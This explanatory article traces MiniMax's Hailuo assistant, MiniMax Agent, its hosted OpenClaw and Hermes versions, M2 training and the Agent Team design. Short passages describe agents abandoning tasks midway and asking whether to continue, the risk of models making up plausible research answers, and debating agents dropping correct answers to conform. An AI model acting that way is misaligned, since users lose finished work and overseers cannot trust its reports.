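# MiniMax Agent and the Hailuo AI assistant

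## The Hailuo assistant and its names, 2023 to early 2025

MiniMax is an artificial intelligence company based in Shanghai. It trains its own models for text, speech, music and video, and earns money from them through consumer apps and a paid API for developers. One of the apps is a general-purpose assistant that answers questions and, since June 2025, also carries out longer tasks as an "agent". The assistant started out in China as Hailuo (海螺, "conch"). MiniMax has since given that name to a video generator, which has caused much of the confusion about the assistant's early history.

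The AI researcher Yan Junjie founded MiniMax, and Dataconomy (2024) lists Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. According to the prospectus for its Hong Kong listing, the company was incorporated in the Cayman Islands in June 2021 and began operating in January 2022. Private investors put in about $1.56 billion over seven rounds, and the last round, in August 2025, valued the company at $4.24 billion. Its shares began trading on 9 January 2026, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). By the end of May the company was preparing a second listing on the Chinese mainland, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026).

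### Chat assistants and agents

A chat assistant replies to each message or attached file, then waits for the user to type again. An agent keeps working towards a goal the user sets. It plans some steps, takes the first, and uses the result to decide on the next, continuing until it judges the task done.

The steps happen through tool calls, which are short structured messages in which the model names a program, such as a search engine or a file editor, and supplies the inputs. Ordinary software runs the program and adds the output to the text the model is working from. Summarising one contract takes a single reply, but comparing forty and putting the differences in a spreadsheet may take dozens of tool calls, and an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

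Long tasks also run into the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The user's instructions, the model's earlier output and the result of every tool call all take up room. MiniMax advertises a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) for M4, its current flagship, but an agent that reads enough web pages can still fill it. One remedy is for the main agent to give part of the job to a sub-agent, which has its own context window and returns only the finished result.

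MiniMax's announcements often mention the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. Without such a standard, developers have to write a separate connector for each pairing of model and tool. MiniMax released a product called MiniMax MCP in April 2025, two months before its agent. AI Agent Index's *MiniMax Agent*, an entry in a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists MCP integration among the agent's advertised uses. The announcements also often mention open weights. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained numbers that make it up, so that others can download the model and run it on their own machines. Companies often call such models "open source", even when the training data is private.

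The line between assistant and agent is less clear than these definitions suggest, because a chatbot that searches the web before it answers has already made a tool call. In a 2026 talk at the Shanghai Forum, a MiniMax vice president divided AI progress into levels from L1 to L5. L1 covers casual chat and simple questions, and L2 covers models that reason before answering, which the speaker dated to 2025. On that scale, the Hailuo assistant was mostly an L1 product with search and a few other tools.

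### The first app

MiniMax had one chat product before the assistant. The company says that in October 2022 it released an experimental app for extended conversations with AI characters, which emphasized emotional interaction, and that about 100,000 people had used it by the end of that year. The app looks more like a forerunner of MiniMax's companion apps, Talkie (June 2023) and Xingye (September 2023), than of anything meant for work or study.

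The assistant's release is hard to date. MiniMax omits it from the list of milestones in the prospectus, though the list includes a music model and an audio tool. The firmest date comes from MWM's *海螺AI*, a third-party copy of the Chinese listing on Apple's App Store, which gives 23 March 2023 as the release date and Shanghai Xiyu Technology as the developer. An app keeps its original release date when the developer renames it, so the date does not establish what the app was called at launch. Its first name was reportedly Hailuo Wenwen (海螺问问, roughly "ask Conch"), but neither the store listing nor the milestone list confirms that.

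The date of the change to Hailuo AI (海螺AI) is also unconfirmed. The store description under that name attributes the app's abilities to a trillion-parameter "mixture-of-experts" model. MiniMax launched its first text model of that type, abab6, in January 2024, so the description is unlikely to be older. At least one English article based on Wikipedia says Hailuo AI launched in March 2024, but the app launched a year before that and the video service five months after. The assistant might have taken the shorter name that month, but that is a guess, and the date could be wrong.

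What the app offered is much clearer. The description that MWM reproduces presents the assistant as Xiao Hailuo, "little conch", a companion for study and work. Users could:

- search the web for news and trending topics;
- upload a file for a summary, then ask questions about its contents;
- hold a spoken conversation in the form of a phone call, which the listing recommends for practising a foreign language;
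- photograph a problem and get a step-by-step explanation;
- draft marketing copy, workplace notices and school essays;
- clone their own voice from ten seconds of audio and share it with friends and family.

The listing also quotes satisfied users. One came for the PDF summaries, then spent a whole morning practising speaking and hoped to get into graduate school. Another used the app to find that day's trending topics on Weibo and Xiaohongshu, two Chinese social networks, and to draw up weekly and monthly plans. The company chose these quotes, so they are not evidence of quality, but they suggest that the app was aimed at students and young office workers who wanted help with one task at a time. Except for voice cloning, little on the list would have distinguished the app from other chatbots of 2024.

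### The models underneath

MiniMax never stated in public documents which model each version of the assistant used, so this has to be inferred from dates. The company called its text models abab. It completed abab 2 in June 2022 and abab 3 in October 2022, then built abab 4, which reasoned faster and cost less to run. The next release, abab5.5, came in May 2023. The app appeared in March 2023, so it presumably ran on one of the earlier models at first.

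The larger technical change came with abab6, which used a mixture-of-experts design. In a conventional dense language model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses at any moment. People's Daily (2025) recounts that in the second half of 2023 most Chinese developers still believed in dense models, while MiniMax worked on the sparse design to save computing costs. The saving matters a good deal for a free chat app, because the company pays to answer every question. MiniMax has since taken the design further with M4, which it says has 2.74 trillion parameters, of which 66 billion, about 2.4 percent, are active at a time.

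In January 2025 MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, a text model with open weights and what the company calls linear attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others. In its standard form, the computation grows with the square of the text's length, so a document ten times as long needs about a hundred times as much computation. With linear attention it needs roughly ten times as much, which makes very long inputs practical. It is not documented whether MiniMax put Text-01 into the assistant immediately. With this release the company dropped the abab name for its text models, which have been called MiniMax ever since.

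### A small assistant in a crowded market

The prospectus gives yearly user figures for the assistant under the name "MiniMax", which its users at the time would not have recognised. The company describes this product as its agent application and says elsewhere in the document that it launched in June 2025, but the tables show 686,000 cumulative users at the end of 2023. Those people must have been using an older product, most likely the chat assistant. A timeline in the prospectus supports this reading with the label "MiniMax (with Agent)".

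Cumulative users reached 13.5 million by the end of 2024, and average monthly users rose from 239,000 in 2023 to 2.2 million in 2024. The monthly figure is the better guide because the cumulative one includes every device that ever activated the app and every account ever registered on the website. It therefore still includes people who tried the assistant once, and it counts some people twice.

After this growth, the product's average monthly users fell by a third, from 2.17 million in the first nine months of 2024 to 1.43 million in the same months of 2025, even though the agent launched partway through the 2025 period. New sign-ups fell by almost half, from 10.3 million to 5.5 million.

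The assistant had never been central to the business and brought in no revenue in 2023 or 2024. The companion apps Talkie and Xingye together had 14.7 million monthly users in 2024 and earned $19.5 million of the company's $30.5 million in revenue.

It was much smaller than the leading Chinese chatbots. According to an AI-generated summary attached to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Renames AI App to Stand Out in China's Crowded Chatbot Market* (2025), DeepSeek had 145 million monthly users in September 2025 and Tencent's Yuanbao had 32.9 million, with ByteDance's Doubao ahead of both. Yuanbao, in third place, thus had about 23 times as many users as MiniMax's product. The two sets of figures use different counting methods and cover slightly different periods, but adjusting for that would not close the gap.

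### Hailuo, Conch and MiniMax

In August 2024, according to the prospectus, MiniMax launched a video-generation service that it also called Hailuo AI. (Dataconomy puts the launch in September.) For some months, the name could refer to either the chatbot or the video generator in China. Abroad it meant the video generator, because the chatbot's store listing supported only one language, while the video service had an English version. Dataconomy's October 2024 review of Hailuo AI covered only the video tool and mentioned document summaries and voice tools as separate MiniMax projects, mostly available only in Mandarin.

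The two products separated in early 2025, and the best evidence is a pair of app releases a day apart. MWM's *MiniMax*, a copy of the App Store record for the international assistant, lists the app's release date as 3 March 2025. The developer is Nanonoble, MiniMax's Singapore subsidiary, and the app's privacy policy is still in a "chat" section of the company's website. On 4 March the Hailuo AI account announced a separate video app. A Taiwanese article on that release, *海螺 AI 手機應用程式正式上架,iOS 和 Android 用戶快來體驗免費影片生成服務* (2025), gives the official store names as "Hailuo AI: Official by MiniMax" and "Hailuo AI: AI Video Generator", and warns of many counterfeits.

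A Chinese product list on the app directory Mergeek has the same division, with "MiniMax Chat" as the assistant and 海螺视频 ("Hailuo Video") as the video service. The list is undated, but it includes MiniMax Audio, which launched in January 2025, so it cannot be much older than the two apps. The App Store dates do not prove what either app was called on release. The evidence dates the renaming no more precisely than early 2025, and the Chinese app may have kept its old name for longer than the international one.

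The video service probably kept the name because it was popular and made money. It averaged 2.17 million monthly users in 2024, a figure that can only cover the months after its launch, so it matched the assistant almost immediately. It also made $2.3 million that year, while the assistant made nothing. By July 2025, People's Daily was describing Hailuo AI as MiniMax's video-generation app, with no mention of a chatbot.

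"Conch" appears to have always been a translation of "Hailuo". The official English store names, the company's social media account and the English text of the prospectus all use Hailuo. The closest exception is an English blurb on Mergeek, written in the company's voice, which mentions "Conch AI and Xingye" as MiniMax's apps. It translates one name and leaves the other in Chinese, which looks like the work of translation software. On MWM's Korean page for the assistant, a caption mistranslates the little conch as a snail.

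The translation "Conch AI" can mislead people reading about the company in English. Some reports on the prospectus use it where MiniMax wrote "Hailuo AI", which there means the video service, so the user and revenue figures beside it don't cover the assistant. In older texts, including the Mergeek blurb, "Conch AI" more likely means the assistant.

| Name | When | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Hailuo Wenwen (海螺问问) | 2023, unconfirmed | Chat assistant |
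| Hailuo AI (海螺AI), Xiao Hailuo (小海螺) | Probably from 2024, until early 2025 or later in China | Chat assistant |
| Hailuo AI, Hailuo Video (海螺视频) | From August 2024 | Video generator |
| MiniMax Chat, MiniMax | From early 2025 | Chat assistant, with the agent added in June 2025 |
| Conch AI | Various | English translation of 海螺AI; the assistant in older texts, the video generator in reports on the prospectus |

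## MiniMax Agent on the web and in the cloud, June 2025 to April 2026

MiniMax's first agent was a news digest called "Today's Personalized News", which a team at the company built around the end of 2024. It gathered information on topics the user had picked, following steps the developers had fixed in advance. The team soon decided that a more flexible agent could handle much more than news, and started on a general one. MiniMax described this history in its 19 June 2025 post announcing MiniMax Agent.

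In a fixed workflow, a programmer sets the order of steps in advance, such as fetching, filtering and summarising articles, and the language model only carries out individual steps. The workflow can't handle a request the programmer did not foresee, such as a chart of how coverage changed over a month. In a general agent, the model chooses the steps itself, so it can attempt far more tasks, but it may choose the wrong steps.

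### The launch

MiniMax said that by the time of the announcement, its staff had been using the agent for nearly 60 days and more than half of the team used it daily. It did not give the team's size. Internal use would therefore have begun in late April 2025, the month MiniMax MCP came out. The company also said its developers had used the agent to experiment with web animations before a product launch. Its public examples were mostly web pages, including an illustrated guide to its new M1 model and an "online Louvre" that the agent reportedly built in three minutes.

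MiniMax also admitted that the agent relied on several models instead of one, which made it less efficient and more expensive to run. The company did not name the models. It had released M1, a reasoning model, two days earlier, but M1 appears in the announcement as the subject of a demonstration, and its role in the agent is unclear.

The AI Agent Index gives the release date as 9 June, the date of the oldest entry in MiniMax's *Changelog*. That entry lists improvements to image search, web scraping and long tasks, so some version must have been running before then. The formal announcement came on 19 June.

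### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a pottery studio wants a website where customers can book and pay for classes. The steps below describe how the agent worked by the autumn of 2025, including several steps that MiniMax added in the weeks after launch.

The user types the request, attaches any files and selects the outside tools the agent may use. According to MiniMax's *User Guide*, the agent may then ask about the requirements. Since 18 July 2025, it has also presented a plan for complex tasks and waited for the user to confirm it. Misunderstandings cost least to correct at this point because MiniMax charges for the resources each task consumes. The company warns that the agent cannot predict or control that amount.

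The agent then chooses the technology, typically React for the pages and Supabase, a hosted database service, for the bookings. MiniMax does not guarantee that the agent will use other technology if asked. MiniMax added support for Supabase on 2 July and for Stripe, which processes card payments, on 10 July. The owner supplies the connection details and keys through a form that MiniMax describes as secure and encrypted. The guide recommends starting with an empty Supabase project because leftover tables with similar names can confuse the agent.

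Next, the main agent divides the work among sub-agents. It already had these in June, when an update let them keep their conversation history between turns. From 9 July the agent could make several tool calls at once, and from 8 August it could run whole tasks in parallel, so it can start looking for photographs before it finishes the booking form.

The agent tests the site by opening it in a browser, clicking buttons and filling in forms as a customer would. MiniMax introduced automated testing alongside the database features and replaced the browser component with its own a week later. Since 18 July, users have been able to test the site themselves instead. Automated testing only catches faults that appear in the steps the agent tries, so it cannot guarantee the "bug-free" applications advertised in the guide.

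Finally, the owner receives the files and a link to the live site. From 1 August the owner could use a custom domain name, and a week later could click on any part of a page and describe a change. If a change goes wrong, the owner can use the checkpoint feature, added on 15 July. "Restore checkpoint" returns the agent to an earlier state, while "edit & regenerate" goes back and runs the task again with new instructions. MiniMax does not explain in the guide or the changelog whether restoring also reverses changes in outside services. If it doesn't, an older version of the site could be connected to a newer version of the database, which would be a problem once customers have paid.

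### Faster runs and longer projects

On 9 July MiniMax reported that it had cut average execution time by 30 percent and token use by 23 percent. It did not publish the tasks it measured or the version it compared against. The same update added parallel tool calls, which save time without necessarily saving tokens, and a program that checks the agent's Python code for errors before the code runs, so that mistakes it catches don't lead to a failed run and a second attempt.

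On 12 September MiniMax added Lightning mode, a free and faster option for simple jobs such as looking something up online or analysing some data. Pro was still the mode for larger projects.

In large projects, the conversation eventually filled the context window. On 20 September, MiniMax added branch sessions to Pro mode, which let the user open a new conversation with the project's current files but none of the old discussion. MiniMax recommended them for projects near the context limit and for stubborn bugs, where a record of failed fixes can mislead the model. But the new session also loses the reasons for earlier decisions unless someone has written them into the files.

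Custom mode followed on 3 December and let users define their own sub-agents. From 7 January 2026, they could also assign different models to the main agent and its sub-agents. Scheduled tasks, also added in December, let the agent start work at set times without a new request.

### How MiniMax trained the M2 models

The AI Agent Index lists M2 as the model behind the agent. MiniMax says it released M2 and M2.1 in the last quarter of 2025 and M2.5 in February 2026. M2.7 was in use by April. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's technical paper, reports that M2 has 229.9 billion parameters, 9.8 billion of them active for each token, and a context window of 192,000 tokens.

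For M2, MiniMax dropped the linear attention it had promoted with Text-01 and returned to standard attention, which requires more computation. The earlier design had seemed just as good on common benchmarks, but at larger scale it fell behind on multi-step reasoning problems. MiniMax also tried to reduce M2's computation by limiting some layers to a sliding window of nearby text. On one test with inputs of 128,000 tokens, the score fell from 90 to 72. This was a serious loss because an agent may need a detail it read a hundred steps earlier.

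MiniMax trained the models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. The record of one attempt, including its reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a trajectory. To produce useful trajectories, the company needed workspaces where the tool calls actually ran and a reliable way to score the output.

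For programming, it collected accepted code changes from public GitHub projects and had agents build a working copy of each project's software environment. The model then tried to fix the bug in that environment. It earned credit only if the tests that had failed before the fix now passed and the tests that had passed before still did.

Complete applications rarely come with tests, so MiniMax had a second agent inspect them. This verifier started each application in an isolated environment and rejected any that did not run. For the rest, it tried the buttons, forms and main functions, then judged the visual design. MiniMax used the share of checks passed to decide which trajectories to keep for training.

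Office work was also scored on the finished file. For spreadsheets, a separate program recalculated the formulas and compared the cells with a reference workbook. A visual scorer judged slides as images, because that is how people see them. In research tasks, the model got credit only if its answer rested on evidence it had retrieved, which discouraged it from making up plausible answers.

The reinforcement learning ran on a system called Forge. Forge keeps the agents separate from the training software and connects them through a gateway that carries every request to the model. It can therefore train a model inside an agent without access to the agent's internal workings. MiniMax reports using Forge with hundreds of agent designs.

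Agent tasks take from seconds to hours, so if the trainer takes attempts strictly in order, a slow one holds up everything behind it. If it takes whichever finishes first, the early batches fill up with easy tasks and training becomes unstable. As a compromise, Forge lets the trainer pick any finished attempt within a window, for example the first 30 percent of the queue, and moves the window forward only as the attempts at its front are used up.

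The reward at each step has three parts:

r = α · r(process) + β · r(speed) + r(performance)

The process term penalises faults such as badly formed tool calls. The speed term shrinks as the attempt takes longer relative to a reference time, which encourages parallel tool calls. The performance term measures success at the task, and α and β weight the other two terms.

The paper compares M2.7 with four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All have since been superseded, so the scores are of historical interest.

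| Benchmark | What it tests | M2.5 | M2.7 | Best of the four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repairing real software | 55.4 | 56.2 | 57.7 (GPT 5.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Work on the command line | 51.7 | 57.0 | 75.1 (GPT 5.4) |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 76.3 | 77.8 | 85.9 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| GDPval-AA | Office tasks | 35.0 | 50.0 | 58.0 (GPT 5.4) |
| VIBE-Pro (MiniMax's own) | Building whole applications | 54.2 | 55.6 | 56.1 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
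| Finance Modeling Pro (MiniMax's own) | Financial models in Excel | 33.8 | 57.0 | 75.3 (GPT 5.4) |

M2.7 was close to the best at repairing software but well behind on command-line tasks and financial modelling, despite a large gain over M2.5. Its near-tie on VIBE-Pro is weak evidence because in that benchmark an agent tries out a running application and judges its appearance, which is almost exactly how MiniMax selected its training data.

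The small number of active parameters mattered more for cost. According to MiniMax's annual report, an hour of continuous M2.5 output at 100 tokens per second costs one dollar, and $10,000 would run four agents for a year. At a dollar an hour, however, $10,000 would run only one agent for about 14 months. Running four for a year would require a price of about 29 cents an hour each, so the second claim presumably assumes slower output.

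### Lessons, the desktop app and Experts

On 6 January 2026 the agent team published five lessons from its first year. One was that many jobs do not need an agent. MiniMax recommended fixed workflows for predictable, well-defined tasks, perhaps with a language model replacing one manual step. It would use an agent only when a problem was too open-ended or ambiguous for anyone to plan the steps in advance. By that standard, a daily news digest with stable sources might have been fine as a workflow. The team had outgrown "Today's Personalized News" because it wanted to do other things as well.

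Another lesson was to try a new model before designing a system around it. In July 2025 MiniMax advertised its method of converting web pages into PowerPoint slides as state of the art. By January 2026 it had replaced that method with models that generate slides as images, at least in its custom modes. The team also preferred quick working demos to long specifications, and judged agents much as it would judge junior employees, by the quality and consistency of their work. Its last point was that a useful agent needs memory and a way to notice events and act on them, as well as tools.

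MiniMax released the desktop app for Mac and Windows on 19 January. Until then, the agent had worked on MiniMax's servers with whatever the user uploaded. On the desktop, it could read and process files in a folder the user selected, and navigate, click and submit forms in the user's browser. A mistake could now damage the user's own files. When MiniMax rebuilt the app in May, it gave it a much more detailed permission system.

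Experts appeared the same day. An Expert is a saved set-up for a recurring job, with its own instructions, models and sub-agents. At first, users needed some understanding of those parts to build one. In late February, version 2.0 let them describe the job in ordinary language and leave the configuration to the agent. KrASIA's *MiniMax rolls out Expert 2.0, MaxClaw* also reported plans for creators to set prices and share revenue.

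In its annual report, MiniMax presents the January workspace as a product version of its internal "agent interns", which it says support nearly 90 percent of employees. In June it reported that half the team used an agent every day, which is a stricter measure than receiving support from one, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

### MaxClaw and MaxHermes

In early 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw became very popular in China. It runs on the user's own computer and connects to messaging apps, email and calendars, so it can, for example, check a mailbox regularly and answer certain messages. Chinese cloud providers and AI companies rushed to offer their own versions, including Tencent's WorkBuddy and Moonshot's Kimi Claw, according to Fortune (2026).

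MaxClaw was MiniMax's hosted version of OpenClaw, built into the MiniMax Agent website. Analytics Vidhya's *A Beginner’s Guide to Building Autonomous AI Agents with MaxClaw* (2026) dates the release to 25 February, while GMT8 Press' *Minimax launches MaxClaw* (2026) dates the company's announcement to the 26th. MaxClaw ran on M2.5 at first and later on M2.7.

OpenClaw normally requires the user to set up software and obtain API keys for a model. In *AI Agents Reimagined for Non-Technical Users*, MiniMax promises a working agent ten seconds after a click, with 50 gigabytes of storage and access through Telegram, Discord or Slack. The agent keeps running when the user's computer is off and remembers preferences and earlier conversations. Users often complained that its scheduled tasks were difficult to manage, and MiniMax added a settings panel on 11 April.

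OpenClaw had security problems at launch, according to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*. Hosting an agent avoids giving it automatic access to everything on the user's laptop, but it puts the user's files and memories on MiniMax's servers, and the agent can still act through any account the user connects. MiniMax's product page covers convenience, features and price, but not security.

MaxHermes followed on 16 April. It is a hosted version of Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the American company Nous Research. In *MaxHermes*, a post on the product-launch site Product Hunt, Zuo described the product as a joint effort with Nous Research. Its main attraction is that it writes its own skills, which are stored instructions that an agent loads when a task requires them. After a complex task, MaxHermes saves the method it used as a skill, then refines it with later use. MiniMax calls this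 "self-evolution". The improvement comes from the saved skills, so a bad method could also persist until the agent or the user corrects it.

### What the AI Agent Index found

The AI Agent Index records what developers have made public about their agents. Its 2025 entry for MiniMax Agent describes the web product running on M2, before MaxClaw and MaxHermes. The fields on control and safety read as follows.

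| Field | Finding |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Level 3: the agent plans and acts over long periods, and the user mainly gives feedback |
| User approval | The user gives further instructions between turns; the model can ask questions |
| Monitoring | Visible reasoning and a trace of all actions |
| Emergency stop | The user can pause or stop the agent at any time |
| Usage statistics | Remaining credits shown in account settings |
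| Sandboxing | Tasks run on MiniMax's servers; no details of isolation disclosed |
| Identifying itself to people | None |
| Identifying itself to websites; rules for web conduct | None found |
| Safety or trust framework | None found |
| Compliance with existing standards | None found |
| Technical guardrails | None found |
| Risks evaluated; internal safety evaluations | None found |
| Outside testing, audits or red-teaming | None found |
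| Bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure | None found |
| Known incidents | None found |

Users could therefore watch the agent and stop it, but they had little public information about how it would behave unsupervised. The same entry lists eight benchmarks of the model's programming, tool use and search.

"None found" means that the Index's researchers found no public evidence. MiniMax may have tested the agent for safety and isolated each user's tasks without publishing anything about either. The last row is reassuring, but incidents can also go unreported. The table omits at least one control, since the changelog shows that from July 2025 the agent asked users to confirm its plan for complex tasks.

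The entry does not record whether the researchers contacted MiniMax or received a reply. The company's later disclosures fill few of the gaps. MiniMax's *Terms & Policy* page links to the training data summary that the EU's AI Act requires for its M3 model, but contains no safety framework. In mid-2026 MiniMax's documentation for the agent consisted of the changelog, the user guide and technical articles, with no separate safety document. The annual report describes a company-wide risk management system in which business teams identify risks, the legal team coordinates the response and internal auditors check the results. This description of corporate governance does not answer the Index's questions about the agent.

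The desktop app's release notes (MiniMax, 2026) list a safeguard from 27 July that requires the agent to ask for confirmation before it publishes, sends or submits anything in the app's built-in browser.

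## Agent teams and the desktop app, May to December 2026

On 1 May 2026 MiniMax replaced its January desktop app with a completely rebuilt version. According to MiniMax's changelog, the new app could run sub-agents in parallel, take instructions through Telegram and the Chinese work app Feishu, and keep separate memories for the user, each agent and each project.

MiniMax called its upgraded agent Mavis, for "MiniMax as a Jarvis", and announced it together with Agent Team, which puts several agents on one job. KDnuggets' *Does MiniMax Agent Actually Make Work Easier?* dates the announcement to 27 May, but Agent Team was already in the changelog on 6 May. On 29 May MiniMax renamed the desktop app MiniMax Code. The name Mavis remained in at least one place, a file-deletion tool called mavis-trash.

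MiniMax released the second rebuild, MiniMax Code 2.0, on 16 July, eleven weeks after the first. It runs on an open-source framework called Pi Agent. 凤凰网's *MiniMax Code 2.0桌面端更新* (2026) reported faster starts and far fewer interruptions and silent hangs, but gave no figures. Stability had been a problem, and in May MiniMax had fixed a fault that made agents restart endlessly and another that left more than 100 stray processes running on Windows.

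MiniMax had planned to open-source the agent alongside its M3 model, which came out on 1 June. The agent's code was still unreleased then, according to The Decoder's *minimax m3 open weight model with a million token context*. The code MiniMax published in September covers only the terminal version, which programmers run from a command line. According to TechNode's *MiniMax open-sources MiniMax Code terminal coding agent* (2026), the code carries the permissive MIT licence and works with other companies' models, but the repository does not include the desktop app, where MiniMax launched Agent Team.

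On 20 August, MiniMax launched MiniMax Design, a dedicated agent for visual work built around its H3 media model, according to Chen's *From building models to task execution* (2026).

### What goes wrong with one agent

In its engineering post on Agent Team, MiniMax explains the design using one example, a user's request for a long article about agent teams, based on 2026 data, in both Markdown (text with simple formatting marks) and HTML (which a browser can display).

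A single agent might manage this, but MiniMax says it often stops early. For example, an agent given seven edits makes three and asks whether to continue with the rest. The company attributes this to "context anxiety" and to the difficulty of training a model to judge when a long task is finished.

On longer runs, the agent also forgets a constraint the user gave ten minutes earlier, or its research notes start to read like marketing copy, and so does whatever it writes from them. Asking it to review the article is of limited help because it checks the work against material it produced itself, which MiniMax compares to being both player and referee.

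The most common complaint MiniMax receives is that the agent seems to be ignoring the user. People who write to an agent in a messaging app expect an answer within seconds, but an agent halfway through an hour of research can't give one.

### The same article with a team

With Agent Team, the user still sends one message. It goes to the Leader, which replies immediately, confirms the goal and decides whether the job is worth splitting. The Leader wouldn't split a job as small as fixing a typo, but it divides the article into tasks.

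Workers carry out the tasks. Several might research different angles at once, then another might write the text from their notes and another produce the two files. Each Worker has its own context and tools, so the one handling the layout doesn't have to read several dozen web pages.

Verifiers check what the Workers produce. When checking research, they look for stable sources such as official pages, treat search caches only as leads, and search for evidence against each claim. A separate check of the finished article covers the content, the formatting and whether the files are intact.

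The Team Engine, which is ordinary program code, moves each task through three states:

**producing → verifying → done**

When a Worker finishes a task, the engine starts the Verifier. If the Verifier finds a problem, such as a statistic in the article that dates from 2024, the task fails verification and the engine wakes the Worker to revise it. The Verifier then checks the revision, and the task is done only when it passes.

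Putting this loop in code guarantees that a check happens, whereas a model left to check its own work might skip it. But the Verifier's judgement still comes from a language model, and if the Worker runs on the same one, both may accept the same plausible mistake. Checks are more reliable in programming, where MiniMax assigns a Tester that must rely on a command, a test or some other executable check, and a separate Reviewer that considers whether the change was a good idea.

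A Worker and a Verifier could also pass the same paragraph back and forth for hours. MiniMax lets the Leader decide how many retries to allow and when to involve the user, and doesn't give a limit in the post. The company wants a person to approve high-risk steps such as merging code or overwriting live data. In early June it added automatic recovery for stuck tasks.

While the agents work, the user can ask the Leader about progress or add another question. The Leader can pass new instructions to a Worker or Verifier that is already running. An ordinary sub-agent takes one prompt and returns one result, so a misunderstanding may go unnoticed until the end. After the run, the agents can save what they learned as memories or skills.

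### What the coordination costs

MiniMax acknowledges that handoffs between agents add work, because one agent's output has to be prepared for the next. For example, the researcher's web pages must be condensed into a digest before the writer can use them. To limit this work, Workers exchange summaries and file paths instead of pasting everything into each other's context.

Keeping every agent informed uses many tokens. If a 2,000-token note stays in the context of six Workers for 20 turns each, the models process 240,000 tokens for that note alone. MiniMax therefore puts larger material on a bulletin board that agents consult when they need it, and uses memory and direct messages for urgent lessons.

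The last step is aggregating the Workers' output. Workers can easily produce ten research drafts in parallel, but turning them into one article with consistent facts, matching citations and a single voice is hard. MiniMax gives this job to the Leader and says that adding Workers to fill the gaps usually backfires.

An agent team also generally takes longer to finish an article than one agent working straight through, because research, writing and checking have to happen in sequence. The user still gets a quick acknowledgement.

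### The *Cost of Consensus* result

MiniMax cites a study of a different kind of team to show that more agents do not automatically give better results. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had ten copies of the same small model work on hard mathematics and science questions. They repeated the experiment with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

Each copy first answered alone. In each of the next two rounds, it received the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning, and could revise its own answer. The most common answer became the group's answer. In one control condition, the copies revised their answers without receiving the others'. In another, they received reasoning about unrelated problems, which helped separate the effect of the other copies' arguments from the effect of a longer prompt.

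Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as isolated self-correction, for equal or lower accuracy. Both conditions used ten agents, so the ratio measures how much communication between agents adds to token use. KDnuggets wrongly presents it as the increase from using a team instead of one agent.

The debates failed partly because the agents conformed. In the worst case, they adopted the majority answer 85.5 percent of the time. Sometimes an agent gave up a correct answer because of another agent's reasoning, and sometimes a correct answer that one agent had found lost the vote. Agents conformed often even when they saw just two others. The evidence is strongest for Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers ran on 1,017 mathematics problems. They ran the other two models on samples of 100, with a margin of error of almost ten percentage points.

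An Agent Team works differently because its agents have separate jobs and don't vote, and a Verifier can consult a source or run a test that the Worker did not. Bertalanič and Fortuna deliberately left out assigned roles and outside coordination, and say their result is not a case against every multi-agent system. They also used short exam-style problems, which are very different from an hour of research with tools. The tokens spent reading other agents' output probably remain a drawback, as does the risk that a confident but mistaken Verifier persuades a Worker to change something that was right.

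Using different models does not remove the problem of high token use either. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a debate system with a mix of models, using more than two agents took many more tokens and gave similar accuracy.

MiniMax concludes from the research that a team needs structure. That is reasonable, but the study only shows an unstructured team failing. Without an example of a structured team succeeding, it isn't evidence that a team of Leaders, Workers and Verifiers works.

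### Has anyone tested it?

There is little direct evidence on how Agent Team compares with a single agent, and MiniMax's engineering post doesn't compare them on the same tasks. A useful comparison would count errors, tokens and hours for both, and let the single agent use as many tokens as the team.

KDnuggets says its hands-on test supports MiniMax's case. The test is a short script that asks M3, through the API, to describe a software circuit breaker in two sentences and count the words with a tool. The article doesn't print the result. Even with the result, the test wouldn't cover agent teams or the desktop app, because the script runs one agent with no Verifier and uses only the API.

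雷峰网's *MiniMax M3 实测*, published on 1 July, tested MiniMax Code by asking it to build a game about running a start-up, with monthly decisions, changing finances and several endings. MiniMax Code, running M3, took about 11 minutes, while Claude Code with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 took about 19. Both games worked. MiniMax Code followed the instructions closely, while Claude Code added random events that made the game more interesting. In a second task, M3 rebuilt MiniMax's home page from two screenshots, with a nearly identical layout but small errors in spacing and alignment.

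So the product could produce working software quickly in the summer of 2026. But one reporter's test with one game can't establish which tool was better or how much Agent Team contributed.

MiniMax advises using a team for long, complex or risky work and a single agent for short, predictable jobs. But when it added a switch between the two modes to the app, in a version from June or early July, it made team the default. The same update retired the separate Deep Research skill, which was barely a month old, and directed its users to the team command.

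### M3, M3.1 Flash and M4

MiniMax designed Agent Team while M2.7 was its main model. It released M3 days after the announcement, with a context window of one million tokens, support for images and video, and the ability to operate a desktop computer. MiniMax's earlier models used linear attention and then standard attention. M3 uses sparse attention, in which the model picks out the blocks of earlier text that seem relevant and attends only to those. MiniMax reports that M3 needs a twentieth of the previous generation's computation per token at a context length of a million tokens.

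M3.1 Flash followed on 19 October as a faster, cheaper model for agents. MiniMax says its median speed is more than 170 tokens per second. An early version had processed over 200 trillion tokens under the name Space Bunny, without users knowing who had made it.

M4 came out in early December and is available in MiniMax Code. MiniMax trained specialist models in 28 fields and merged them. It also used the equivalent of 20 percent of its pre-training computation for reinforcement learning. M4 scored 47 points on the general index of the independent tester Artificial Analysis, up from 19 for M3, according to IT之家's *MiniMax M4获Artificial Analysis 47分，下一代M4.1已在开发中* (2026). On the command-line test Terminal-Bench 4.1, the score rose from 2 to 56 percent, though the rival Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 68.

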